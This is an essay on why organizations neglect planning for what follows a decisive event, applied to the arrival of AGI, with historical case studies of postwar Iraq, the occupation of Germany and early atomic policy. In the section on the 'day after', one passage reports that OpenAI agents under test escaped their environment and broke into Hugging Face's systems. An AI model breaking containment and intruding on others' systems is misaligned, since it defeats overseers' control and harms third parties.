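# Planning for the day after powerful AI arrives, and why organizations neglect it

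## What aftermath planning is and how to tell whether it was neglected

Aftermath planning means preparing, before a decisive event, for the conditions and decisions that will follow it. The event may be an enemy's surrender, the fall of a government, the first working example of a new weapon, or an AI system that can do most of the work people do. Governments and companies that race toward such events tend to spend years and large sums on reaching them, and comparatively little on what they will do afterward. Most of the evidence comes from war. According to HistoryNet, Gideon Rose studied America's wars from the First World War to Iraq for his book *How Wars End* and found that smooth endings were the exception.

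The neglect is puzzling because the aftermath is often the bigger job. A US-led coalition that included Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, and took Baghdad and drove out Saddam Hussein in less than a month, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war. War on the Rocks pointed out that major combat was the shortest and most straightforward phase in both Iraq and Afghanistan, although the US military's standard chart of a campaign shows it taking the most time and effort. Stabilizing Iraq afterwards took more troops than major combat did.

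### Milestones, end states and the work between them

The milestone is the event an organization is racing toward, which for the coalition was the fall of Saddam Hussein's government. The end state is the lasting condition that reaching the milestone should bring about. US planners defined it for Iraq as "a durable, secure and stable Iraq sustained by Iraqis", with the rule of law well established, infrastructure working and an Iraqi national government in charge. *Planning and preparation for a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, January to March 2003*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, quotes this wording, which British commanders copied into their own papers. An army can force the milestone in weeks, but the end state also depends on police officers, engineers, foreign donors and what Iraqis themselves want. In American doctrine, planning "begins with the end state in mind", according to The Lightning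 Press' *JP 5-0, Joint Planning (2017)*, a summary of the military's planning manual.

Stabilization means restoring security, basic services and working government after fighting ends or a regime falls. In Basra, the southern Iraqi city that British troops took in April 2003, the most urgent part was stopping the looters. The *Stabilization Assistance Review* (2018), by the State Department, USAID and the Department of Defense, defines stabilization more politically, as creating conditions in which legitimate local authorities can manage conflict peaceably and keep violence from returning. The three agencies put its usual length at one to five years. They distinguished it from humanitarian aid, which the US government gives on the basis of need, and from longer-term reconstruction. They also admitted that the concept was still ill-defined after decades of practice, and said this was partly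 to blame for repeated mistakes.

US war plans of the 2000s called operations after major combat "Phase IV". One Phase IV question, which British officials had not decided, was who would pay Iraq's public employees. Numbering the aftermath last may have encouraged people to leave it until last, although British planners called Phase IV "strategically decisive". The term is now dated, because the Pentagon removed the six-phase model from a later edition of its manual, *Joint Planning*, though it kept phases as a planning tool.

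### A milestone without an agreed date

The milestone AI companies most often name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Definitions differ. OpenAI described AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, attributes to AI researchers a stricter definition that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Two of those researchers, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, turned this into a list of ten feats, including mastering a new video game within hours. Superintelligence, a further step, is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

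In September 2026, several industry leaders said that AGI had arrived, or nearly so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Astra had achieved AGI. He had said much the same of earlier systems in March, and Kahn (2026) observed then that no one could agree on what the claim meant (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'*).

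Both men have a financial stake in the answer, and others immediately doubted them. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test Brockman had cited as evidence, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The economist Basil Halperin pointed to the bond market, telling Roytburg that real interest rates would be far higher if investors expected AI to raise growth enormously.

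Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has backed away from the term AGI. According to Information Age, he called it an "irrelevant marketing term", allowed that it was "sort of" here, and said that people at OpenAI talk more of a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". OpenAI's 2026 principles already focused less on a future AGI and more on the present than its 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), he thinks the change is already starting, even though humans are still in charge and ordinary life feels much as it did before.

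For planning, who is right about Astra matters less than whether anyone will ever be able to say which day AGI arrived. Baghdad fell on a specific date, but if Altman's ramp is the better description, the "day after" AGI is a period that may have already begun. In that case, a plan that starts only once everybody agrees AGI has arrived may never start.

### What people mean by "the day after" in AI

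The phrase has at least three uses, and they call for different preparations.

Some people use "aftermath planning" to mean planning the response to an AI disaster. A small incident of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development work afterwards, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has since written that a genuine loss of control is entirely possible if nobody acts. Preparing for that is a kind of emergency planning, because somebody has to know in advance which systems to shut off and whom to tell. One tool is the day-after exercise, in which officials or executives respond to a simulated event as if it had just happened.

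Others have in mind the backlash to a disaster, meaning public anger and the laws that legislators would rush to pass. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the country could not pause AI development because China would not. A bad enough accident might make that position hard to hold within days. Preparing for a backlash therefore mostly means working out good rules before anyone demands them.

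The builders may also succeed. In that case the systems do what their makers hoped and nobody loses control of them, but society has to adapt to them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* raises three questions relevant to this case: how to govern such systems, how to distribute their benefits fairly and how to share access to them. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* describes what the company expects success to look like, including double-digit economic growth, affordable health care and rapid scientific progress. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI with the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s and changed ordinary life there, though its benefits reached people unevenly.

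For AI, aftermath planning mainly means preparing for success. Growth and better health care, like a stable Iraq, are end states. A plan would also have to settle who does what to bring them about, and who pays. Preparing for disaster is not enough, because a company could rehearse for every breach its engineers can imagine and still have nothing prepared for the case in which nothing goes wrong.

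### Why neither the outcome nor the paperwork settles the matter

It is fairer to judge an aftermath plan by what the people in charge knew beforehand, or could have found out, than by how things turned out. Luck can rescue people who prepared nothing, and aftermaths often go badly whatever anyone prepared. More than half of the armed conflicts that reach peace relapse into violence, at a median of seven years, according to data that the State Department, USAID and Department of Defense cited. A relapse is therefore weak evidence about the planners.

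Tony Blair, the British prime minister who took his country into Iraq, told the Iraq Inquiry that with hindsight the military campaign had been relatively easy and "it was the aftermath that was hard". In his defence, he said nobody could have known this at the time. The inquiry answered that hindsight was unnecessary, because he had been warned before the invasion. In September 2002, for example, the British ambassador in Washington wrote that Iraq would probably make pacifying Afghanistan "look like child's play". The Institute for Government's *Chilcot report* reproduces the passage in which the inquiry judged the planning "wholly inadequate" in view of information the government already had. Because the judgment rests on that information, it would stand even if Iraq had stayed calm by luck.

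Long plans and statements of concern are also weak evidence of preparation, because staff can write papers for months, and leaders can stress the problem, without anyone being obliged to act. Before the invasion of Iraq, the US end states included maintaining civil order, British intelligence had identified the risk of lawlessness, and Tony Blair had told his military chiefs in January 2003 that the aftermath was "the 'Issue'". Yet the Iraq Inquiry found that the formal order that the head of the British armed forces issued on March 18 contained no instruction on how to restore safety if lawlessness broke out.

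### Five tests

Records of dates, appointments, budgets and meetings from before the milestone are better evidence. Five tests use these records.

One test is how long before the milestone planning began. Governments need months or years to train administrators and reach agreements with one another, so a late start limits what a plan can contain. Rose also told HistoryNet that even fluid situations tend to freeze once the shooting stops, so a government should secure whatever it absolutely wants before then. A late start is not always neglect. Deferral, which means deliberately leaving a question until after the milestone, when people will know more or have better tools, can be sensible. Honest deferral is usually recognizable, because somebody has written the question down and said when to return to it. AGI is a blurred milestone, so lead time is hard to count in months, and it is more useful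 to establish which decisions were still open when planning began.

An aftermath plan also needs a planning owner, a person or office answerable for it, with a budget and the authority to have others carry it out. An adviser who writes memos or a committee that can only coordinate does not qualify. In Britain, three ministers shared responsibility for post-war Iraq until after the invasion, and the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that anyone took charge of the worst case when officials raised it. The owner's authority also has to extend across the usual divisions of responsibility. Rose thinks that leaving the fighting to soldiers and the politics to civilians seems logical but has been disastrous every time governments have tried it.

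The share of its staff and money that an organization gives to aftermath planning can help show how seriously it takes what it says about the aftermath. The absolute amount can be misleading, since a rich organization can hire a respectable planning team and still give it a negligible part of its attention. Nobody knows the right share, though, and planning costs much less than armies or data centers, so a small share doesn't prove neglect. It helps to compare the resources with the task that the plan describes. The British Foreign Office fell short by that measure, because it had neither the people nor the money for nation-building on the scale Iraq required, and did not expect to do any.

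One way to tell whether aftermath planning was neglected is to check whether anyone challenged the plan's assumptions and whether the plan changed as a result. British policy on Iraq rested on several hopeful assumptions, including that the United States would lead the post-war effort effectively and that reconstruction would take place in safe conditions. According to the Iraq Inquiry, officials and ministers seldom questioned such assumptions and did not always follow up when they did. Rose advises making assumptions explicit and having backup plans in case the crucial ones fail. A day-after exercise can expose a weak assumption, but it does little good if the participants then leave the plan unchanged.

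The hardest test to pass is whether the plan could change the decision to go ahead. An organization can ensure that it does with a readiness gate, a rule that it may not attempt the milestone until stated preparations for the aftermath are in place. The British government had no such rule for the invasion of Iraq. It knew the American plan had shortcomings but never formally considered making its participation conditional on a satisfactory one. Failing this test is sometimes excusable. No Allied government in 1944 would have let Germany fight on until the occupation manuals were ready, and in such a war planners can at most influence how and when an army advances. An organization that chooses when to attempt its milestone has less of an excuse.

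### Where the explanations differ

Explanations of neglect fall into three groups: incentives, bureaucracy, and overconfidence. The incentive explanation is that the people in charge gain from reaching the milestone and bear little of the harm that follows, and that in a race anyone who stops to prepare may fall behind. The bureaucratic explanation is that existing organizations were built for other work and none is clearly responsible for the aftermath, so the people who understand it seldom have the power to act. The overconfidence explanation is that leaders expect the aftermath to be easy or, as the political scientist Aaron Rapport argues, think about it too abstractly because it is further off in time. The tests can help tell these explanations apart. An inadequate budget suggests incentives, a good plan that nobody is responsible for suggests bureaucracy, and many unexamined assumptions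 suggest overconfidence, although a single case can easily show all three.

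## Germany, 1942 to 1949: occupation planning that began before victory

People who argue that aftermath planning works usually cite the US occupation of Germany. American officers began training to govern occupied territory in the spring of 1942, three years before Germany surrendered, and by 1949 the western part of the country had an elected government. The Army prepared early to run Germany, but its political superiors did not settle what kind of Germany they wanted until two years after the war. *Transitioning to Occupation and Liberation* (Mahoney, 2014), which contrasts Germany with Iraq, is therefore only partly right to attribute the success in Germany to years of preparation across the whole US government.

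### An army that remembered 1918

When American troops occupied the Rhineland after the First World War, they had no officers trained for civil work. Colonel I. L. Hunt, who handled civil affairs there, wrote in 1920 that the Americans had to develop each policy "bit by bit" and made mistakes out of inexperience. In July 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the Second World War, the Army published a field manual on military government. Its principles for any occupation plan included military necessity, flexibility and the welfare of the governed. In the Army's official history, *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany 1944-1946*, Ziemke (1975) judges that what the Army did in those years was in some ways more significant than the later plans for Germany itself.

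The War Department, which ran the Army, opened a School of Military Government in Charlottesville, Virginia, in the spring of 1942 and later set up more training schools at universities, according to the Virginia Quarterly Review. In 1943 it created a Civil Affairs Division in Washington to direct this work. The division's chief, Major General John Hilldring, had served briefly in the Rhineland occupation as a young officer, according to ARSOF History's *Major General John Henry Hilldring*. The Army used "civil affairs" for dealing with civilians in liberated countries such as France and "military government" for ruling enemy territory, but many of the same people prepared for both.

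Staff arrived slowly. In November 1943 the War Department authorized 92 officers for the civil affairs division of the Allied planning headquarters in London, but by the third week of the month only 15 had been assigned. The division's advisory branches had nearly 200 officers, few of them American. In February 1944 the junior officers and enlisted men went to Manchester. Metzger (2014) recalled in a memoir that they trained there in a dimly lit brick building.

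### Plans for a collapse that did not come

Lieutenant General Frederick Morgan, the British officer who ran the London headquarters, had the main job of planning the invasion of France, but he also had orders to prepare for a sudden end to German resistance. He began this work on May 22, 1943, more than a year before D-Day, because he thought Germany might collapse as suddenly as it had in 1918 (McCreedy, 1995, *Planning the Peace*). His staff called the plan Rankin and divided it into three cases: a weakening that would allow an early invasion, a German withdrawal to the pre-war borders, and unconditional surrender. They thought surrender was the most likely, and by the end of October 1943 they had finished a plan for it that required 25 divisions.

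The plan covered how to march into an unresisting Germany and disarm its army, but not what to do with the disarmed soldiers or the police. Morgan's staff had no policy to work from, because Washington, London and Moscow were still arguing about the postwar world. The planners asked for an early decision on policy in the draft they sent to the Quebec Conference in August 1943. Churchill and Roosevelt told them to continue planning.

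By early 1944 the Germans were reinforcing France, and the Allies had to assume that they would fight their way into Germany and govern it as they went. Rankin evolved into Operation Eclipse, the occupation plan, which provided for disarming German forces, setting up military government, and sending home Allied prisoners of war and foreign forced laborers.

McCreedy admires commanders who spared staff for occupation planning while they were preparing the invasion. He argues that political leaders are unlikely to give planners a clear end state, because they disagree among themselves and have to keep allies happy. But he thinks planners can help produce one by asking questions and circulating drafts. The dates give his argument modest support at best. Morgan's staff asked for a policy in August 1943, and the main American directive was not final until April 1945, twenty months later and only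 weeks before the surrender.

### Who would govern

Roosevelt thought governing civilians was mostly work for civilians, and he did not give the Army the lead until November 1943. Some soldiers were uneasy about having it. Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, wanted a senior civilian to head civil affairs, both for the expertise and as "a kind of lightning conductor", according to Ziemke's chapter *The Supreme Command*. He asked for John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, but the War Department would not release him, and Hilldring declined the post.

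Officers also quarreled over the chain of command. In Sicily and Italy, military government had been a largely separate organization. Some officers wanted to repeat this in Germany, while others wanted each combat commander to be responsible for the civilians in his area, with civil affairs officers on his own staff. Smith seemed to favor a separate organization in February 1944 but decided against it in March. Shipping was one of the better arguments for his decision. Relief supplies in the Mediterranean had been the last to get space on ships, and a commander responsible for civilians would have to plan for their supplies along with his own.

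### Roosevelt and the Morgenthau Plan

The fight over the purpose of the occupation was worse. In the summer of 1944, Eisenhower's headquarters drafted a handbook for the officers who would govern Germany. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, thought it much too lenient and complained to Roosevelt, who had the handbook withdrawn for revision. Morgenthau wanted to strip Germany of heavy industry. At their second Quebec conference, on September 15, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to a version of his plan. It called for shutting down the industries of the Ruhr and the Saar as part of turning Germany into "largely an agricultural country", as quoted in *Québec Conference 1944 (OCTAGON)*.

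The plan soon reached the newspapers, and Roosevelt backed away from it, but it had already done some damage. That December, William Donovan, head of the US wartime intelligence service, told Roosevelt that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had used Morgenthau's ideas to convince many Germans that defeat would mean enslavement. Donovan thought this made them fight harder. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, made a similar complaint to Morgenthau, according to HistoryNet.

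On October 20, 1944, Roosevelt answered a memorandum on Germany from Cordell Hull, his secretary of state. "I dislike making detailed plans for a country which we do not yet occupy," he wrote in *Memorandum by President Roosevelt to the Secretary of State* (1944). He did immediately approve dissolving the Nazi Party, controlling the press, and disarming Germany so thoroughly that it could never again build any aircraft. He also agreed to leave open whether to partition the country. On the economy, he accepted Hull's paper in principle but admitted that he did not understand part of it, and said that much would depend on what the Allies found when they got there.

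The remark that people quote as an example of neglect is closer to deferral, which had some justification. Plans made from Washington could easily be wrong about conditions in a country under bombardment, and the Morgenthau affair had just shown how much harm a leaked plan could do. Johnstone (1966), in a study of how the United States became committed to West Berlin, described a conflict between the need to plan and the political danger in planning. Roosevelt also did not drop the subject. In November the State Department sent him a draft on the German economy that he had asked for. In the accompanying note, which the Office of the Historian has published as *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1944), the department pointed out that the draft was only seven pages long, as promised.

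Still, he set no date for deciding, and his premise was out of date. American officers had been governing German villages for five weeks.

### What the first officers found

Military government began on September 15, 1944, in Roetgen, a place of about 2,500 people just inside the German border. Ziemke's chapter *The Rhineland Campaign, 1944* describes the routine. Officers posted Eisenhower's proclamation, found or appointed a mayor, collected weapons, imposed a curfew and registered every adult. At first they had to post a substitute notice, because headquarters had withdrawn the proclamation after Washington objected to its wording. First Army reached the border before it received the handbook. Until March 1944, the entire army had only one copy of the field manual on military government.

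First Army complained that the teams trained for Germany were short of men, especially interpreters. Only nine of the 24 officers assigned to public safety had any police experience. First Army sent most of the teams back to school in Belgium until it needed them.

Choosing mayors was hard because the Nazi Party had enrolled most of the able administrators. In Stolberg, the Americans dismissed a competent mayor who had joined the party in 1933 and appointed a schoolteacher whom the Nazis had demoted. In nearby Würselen, an American major stopped his jeep beside a mine cashier in a wing collar, asked around about him, and had him made mayor the next day. He held the post for eighteen days, until the Americans learned that he had been paying party dues out of fear for his job.

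These were small problems in a strip of territory about ten miles deep. In May 1945 the Army had to deal with millions of German prisoners and three million hungry forced laborers, and it lacked the relief organization to cope. The planners had expected to take over a working system of local government and supervise it. That system had collapsed as the Allies advanced, so officers had to discard many of the details in their manual, according to HistoryNet.

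### JCS 1067 and its replacement

JCS 1067, a directive named after the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who issued it, was supposed to guide the American occupiers. Officials in Washington had been drafting it since September 1944. The British objected, and the Americans eventually gave up trying to make it a joint policy. It required the Army to treat Germany as a defeated enemy and to rebuild the economy only as far as needed to prevent disease and unrest. American soldiers could not fraternize with Germans, and former Nazis were to lose their places in public life and senior positions in business. The rules stayed officially in force until mid-1947, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945).

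Officials began to doubt the directive within months. The Governmental Affairs Institute's *Study of Policy Guidance Provided for US Military Government in Germany, WWII*, an analysis prepared for the Army, calls the last three months of 1945 a time of reconsideration in Washington and in Germany. In October the military government's industry specialists argued that a few specific controls would be enough to stop Germany from rearming, and that its neighbors needed its factories. A board under the economist Calvin Hoover calculated what it would take to give Germans their standard of living of 1932, a Depression year. The board concluded that severe industrial disarmament would make it difficult, if not impossible, to provide this and pay for the occupation.

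General Lucius Clay, who ran the military government day to day, was careful not to endorse Hoover's views. Officials put off some decisions because nobody knew whether to reinterpret JCS 1067 or rewrite it. They reinterpreted it for a year and a half before JCS 1779 replaced it in July 1947. The new directive made a stable and productive Germany an American aim, on the grounds that Europe could not prosper without one.

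### What the early start bought

The Army had three years to train officers and two to plan how to enter Germany, but those officers began work without an agreed view of the occupation's purpose. An Army history hosted by ibiblio found that Eisenhower often lacked official policy when he most needed it. The Allies did know that Germany must not be armed or Nazi, and that was enough for the first weeks.

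Responsibility for planning was split in the same way. After March 1944, the combat commander was clearly in charge of governing a captured town, with officers on his staff to help him. The Civil Affairs Division in Washington had the secretary of war's backing. Planning for how to carry out the occupation therefore had a clear owner, although this took four years from the first field manual. But only the president could settle the dispute between the State, War and Treasury departments over the end state, and he preferred to wait.

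Occupation planning received modest resources compared with the invasion. Smith limited the policy staff for civil affairs at Eisenhower's headquarters to about 35 officers, and told the general who had proposed sixty that it did not need so many. When the war ended, Eisenhower had about ninety divisions available to keep order, far more than the 25 the planners had requested, because he had needed them to win the war. As the combat troops went home, the Army built a police force for its part of Germany. The force became operational in July 1946, according to *United States Constabulary*.

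The planners handled some assumptions better than others. Rankin had three cases because Morgan did not trust a single forecast, and his staff changed their plans when the collapse did not come. But they do not seem to have prepared seriously for a Germany without local government. Gideon Rose pointed out to HistoryNet that nobody had specified how to supply West Berlin if the Soviet Union cut it off. When it did so in 1948, the Western powers had to improvise an airlift.

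The planners could not delay the Allied advance, but it was slow enough to give military government teams eight months of practice on German soil before the surrender. If Germany had collapsed suddenly, as Morgan had feared, the teams would have had no such practice.

### Whether Germany would have recovered anyway

Colonel Jay Liddick, introducing Millen's *Bury the Dead, Feed the Living* (2019), says that military government paved the way for a democratic and prosperous Germany, but Germany also had other advantages. It had been an industrial country with elections, political parties and a professional civil service. Its defeat was so complete that few people wanted to keep fighting, and the Soviet threat gave Germans and Americans a reason to cooperate.

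There is strong evidence that defeat itself kept German civilians calm. Ziemke found that the Americans recorded no serious act by a civilian against Allied troops in the first three weeks of the occupation. An Allied observer noted that anybody could have cut the cables that lay along every road, but people were too busy looking after themselves. The officers had barely started work, so their training can't explain the calm. McCreedy himself concedes that such a complete victory may limit what can be learned from the case.

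Earlier institutions also mattered, although by 1945 their offices had collapsed and mostly the people with experience remained. The schoolteacher in Stolberg had supported the republic in the 1920s, and training American officers to look for men like him was useful only because such men existed.

The Soviet zone complicates the objection. Eastern Germany had much the same institutions and had suffered the same defeat, yet it became a dictatorship, so what the occupiers did must have mattered a great deal. But the American decisions that mattered most for recovery were the new directive of 1947, the new currency of 1948, and Marshall Plan aid. These came after the war, when the Soviet threat had made a weak Germany look dangerous. They drew little on the wartime plans, and JCS 1067 had discouraged recovery.

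The first year of the occupation offers the strongest case for planning. In the winter of 1945 to 1946, Germans were short of food and fuel, and the military government set up community kitchens that could serve four and a half million meals a month in Bavaria alone. No wartime planner had foreseen how much of Germany would need feeding, but the Army had people in place who were responsible for getting people fed.

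## The atomic bomb, 1944 to 1946: late planning for a world with nuclear weapons

Of the historical cases, the atomic bomb is the closest to a race for a new technology. Roosevelt approved full production of the bomb in June 1942, a few weeks after the Army opened its school for occupation officers. The Army spent the next three years preparing to govern Germany, but the government did not set up a high-level committee on postwar atomic policy until May 1945. About ten weeks later, the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the bomb, tested one in New Mexico.

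Roosevelt and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, had discussed "after-war control" at some length as early as October 9, 1941, according to the Department of Energy's official history *First Steps Toward International Control*, but nothing followed from the conversation.

### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

The physicist Niels Bohr learned of the project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943. He thought that an arms race would follow the war unless the Allies told the Soviet Union about the bomb and began discussing its control while they were still allies. In a memorandum of July 3, 1944, he warned Roosevelt that a temporary advantage might not be worth "a perpetual menace to human security", a passage he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr gave no details of how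 control would be verified or what would happen to existing weapons and factories.

Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He left the second meeting believing he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt saw him mainly as a possible security risk. In September, a few days after approving a version of Morgenthau's plan in Quebec, the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected telling the world about the bomb in order to reach an agreement on its control. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.) They agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan, promised each other full collaboration after the war, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

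### Advisers in the dark

Roosevelt showed this memorandum to none of his advisers. On September 22 the White House summoned Bush without telling him the subject. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Roosevelt brought up a visit from Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice in touch with Bohr, who was worried about what would happen to the project after the war. Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Three days later Bush complained to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that the president had negotiated with Churchill without American advice. Bush wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944, Atomic Archive) that Roosevelt had "thought the matter only part way through".

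Stimson urged Bush and his closest colleague on the bomb, the chemist James Conant, to write down their own ideas. They did so on September 30. They expected the Soviet Union to catch up within three or four years. To head off an arms race, they proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely under an international organization, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site. In October Bush wrote to Conant about the long-term control of biological weapons, partly because he thought it would help them decide what to do about the bomb. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the September proposal to Roosevelt.

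Scientists in Chicago were working on the same question. They had built the first reactor, and by late 1944 they had more time to think about the future than colleagues still designing the bomb. In November a committee under Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, finished a survey called *Prospectus on Nucleonics*. Most of it dealt with research and industry, but one part warned that the United States could not rely on a lasting lead and called for an international authority. Jeffries sent it to Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago work. The survey does not seem to have influenced policymakers.

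### The last twelve weeks

Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, and his successor, Harry Truman, knew almost nothing about the bomb. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told him on April 25 that within four months the United States would probably have a weapon that could destroy a city, and that it could not expect to keep its lead indefinitely. American officials did not have a reliable copy of what Roosevelt and Churchill had signed at Hyde Park, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

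In early May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb, on publicity and on postwar policy. It was "interim" because he expected a permanent body to replace it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014). Its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. Stimson told the committee that the bomb might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up" or a means of securing peace. Members and advisers disagreed about which it would be and how soon the Soviets could build one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need twenty years. Byrnes wanted to build bombs as fast as possible and use the American monopoly to make Moscow more manageable. The committee tentatively concluded that the United States should both stay ahead and seek an agreement.

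Compton told his Chicago staff about these discussions on June 2, and they quickly formed a committee under the physicist James Franck. On June 11, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make it much harder to win other countries' trust afterwards, and that the United States should first demonstrate the bomb away from any inhabited city. A panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. But their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Atomic Archive, 1945) recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking for ideas on how to cooperate. The Interim Committee agreed that Truman should tell the Soviets, and added that he might suggest future talks.

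American officials had timed the Potsdam Conference, where Truman would meet Stalin, to coincide with the first test of the bomb, code-named Trinity. The test succeeded on July 16. Eight days later Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual force. He did not call it atomic or propose any talks. Stalin, whose spies had already told him about the project, said he hoped the Americans would use the weapon well against Japan.

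| Step | Date | Time before the Trinity test |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt | July 3, 1944 | 12 months |
| Hyde Park memorandum | September 18 or 19, 1944 | 10 months |
| Bush and Conant's memorandum to Stimson | September 30, 1944 | 9½ months |
| Jeffries report | November 1944 | 8 months |
| Stimson's briefing of Truman | April 25, 1945 | 12 weeks |
| Interim Committee begins work | early May 1945 | 10 weeks |
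| Franck Report | June 11, 1945 | 5 weeks |

### Laws and treaties after Hiroshima

The Interim Committee did finish one thing, a draft law on who would control atomic energy inside the United States. It reached Truman shortly after Japan surrendered, and on October 3 he asked Congress to pass it quickly as the May-Johnson bill. Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, objected, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Critics thought the bill gave the military too much power, and Truman dropped it within months. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute in December, and after long arguments over security, Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. The act put a civilian commission in charge and ended the sharing of atomic information with Britain, which Roosevelt had promised Churchill would continue.

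International policy took even longer to settle. At Potsdam, Stimson had suggested using the atomic monopoly to push the Soviet Union toward political freedom. He had changed his mind by September 11, when he urged a direct approach to Moscow in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945). Ten days later he told the Cabinet that "the secret will give itself away", according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*. Some listeners thought he was proposing to give the Soviets the bomb. In November Bush complained to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular".

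On January 7, 1946, Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspections alone could not work, because a country could use the same plants to make fuel or bombs. The consultants proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The plan relied partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants admitted that denaturing was not foolproof, and it never became a practical safeguard.

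Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, so he changed the plan. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the UN Security Council, and returned mining to private companies. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have let the United States learn a great deal and then back out. He presented the plan on June 14. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss how to check compliance.

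Neither side changed its position. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had failed by early 1947 because the Soviets could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Secrecy and momentum

Most of the people who thought about the aftermath could not reach the people who would make the decisions. Bohr had to work through a Supreme Court justice who was not supposed to know about the bomb. Bush and Conant wrote their proposal without seeing the Hyde Park memorandum, which had already rejected their central idea. In June 1945, three weeks before the Trinity test, hardly any of the delegates who signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco knew that the bomb existed.

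Secrecy was reasonable while Germany might be building a bomb. It also gave Groves great influence over questions that had little to do with engineering, because he could tell his opponents that they lacked the facts. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the project's secrecy rules stifled scientists who thought the Soviets could find enough good uranium to build a bomb soon. The rules were more effective at keeping the bomb secret from American diplomats than from Stalin, because the Soviets had known about the project since 1942.

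The reason for the race also changed, but work on the bomb continued at full speed. The project had started out of fear of a German bomb. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Potsdam conference became the project's new deadline.

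This was not only inertia, since the war with Japan was still killing people and Roosevelt and Churchill had mentioned Japan as a target before Alsos reached Strasbourg. But by April 23, 1945, Groves was offering two reasons for the bomb in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945). It would end the war sooner, and if the United States kept its lead, the country would be safer and world peace more likely. The second reason assumed an answer to the question Bohr, Bush and Conant had been asking, and no one in authority had yet examined it.

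### Whether Stalin would have agreed

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better planning would have produced a treaty. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning any of several causes would have been enough to cause it. After Hiroshima, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. He would probably have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to the Soviet state. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

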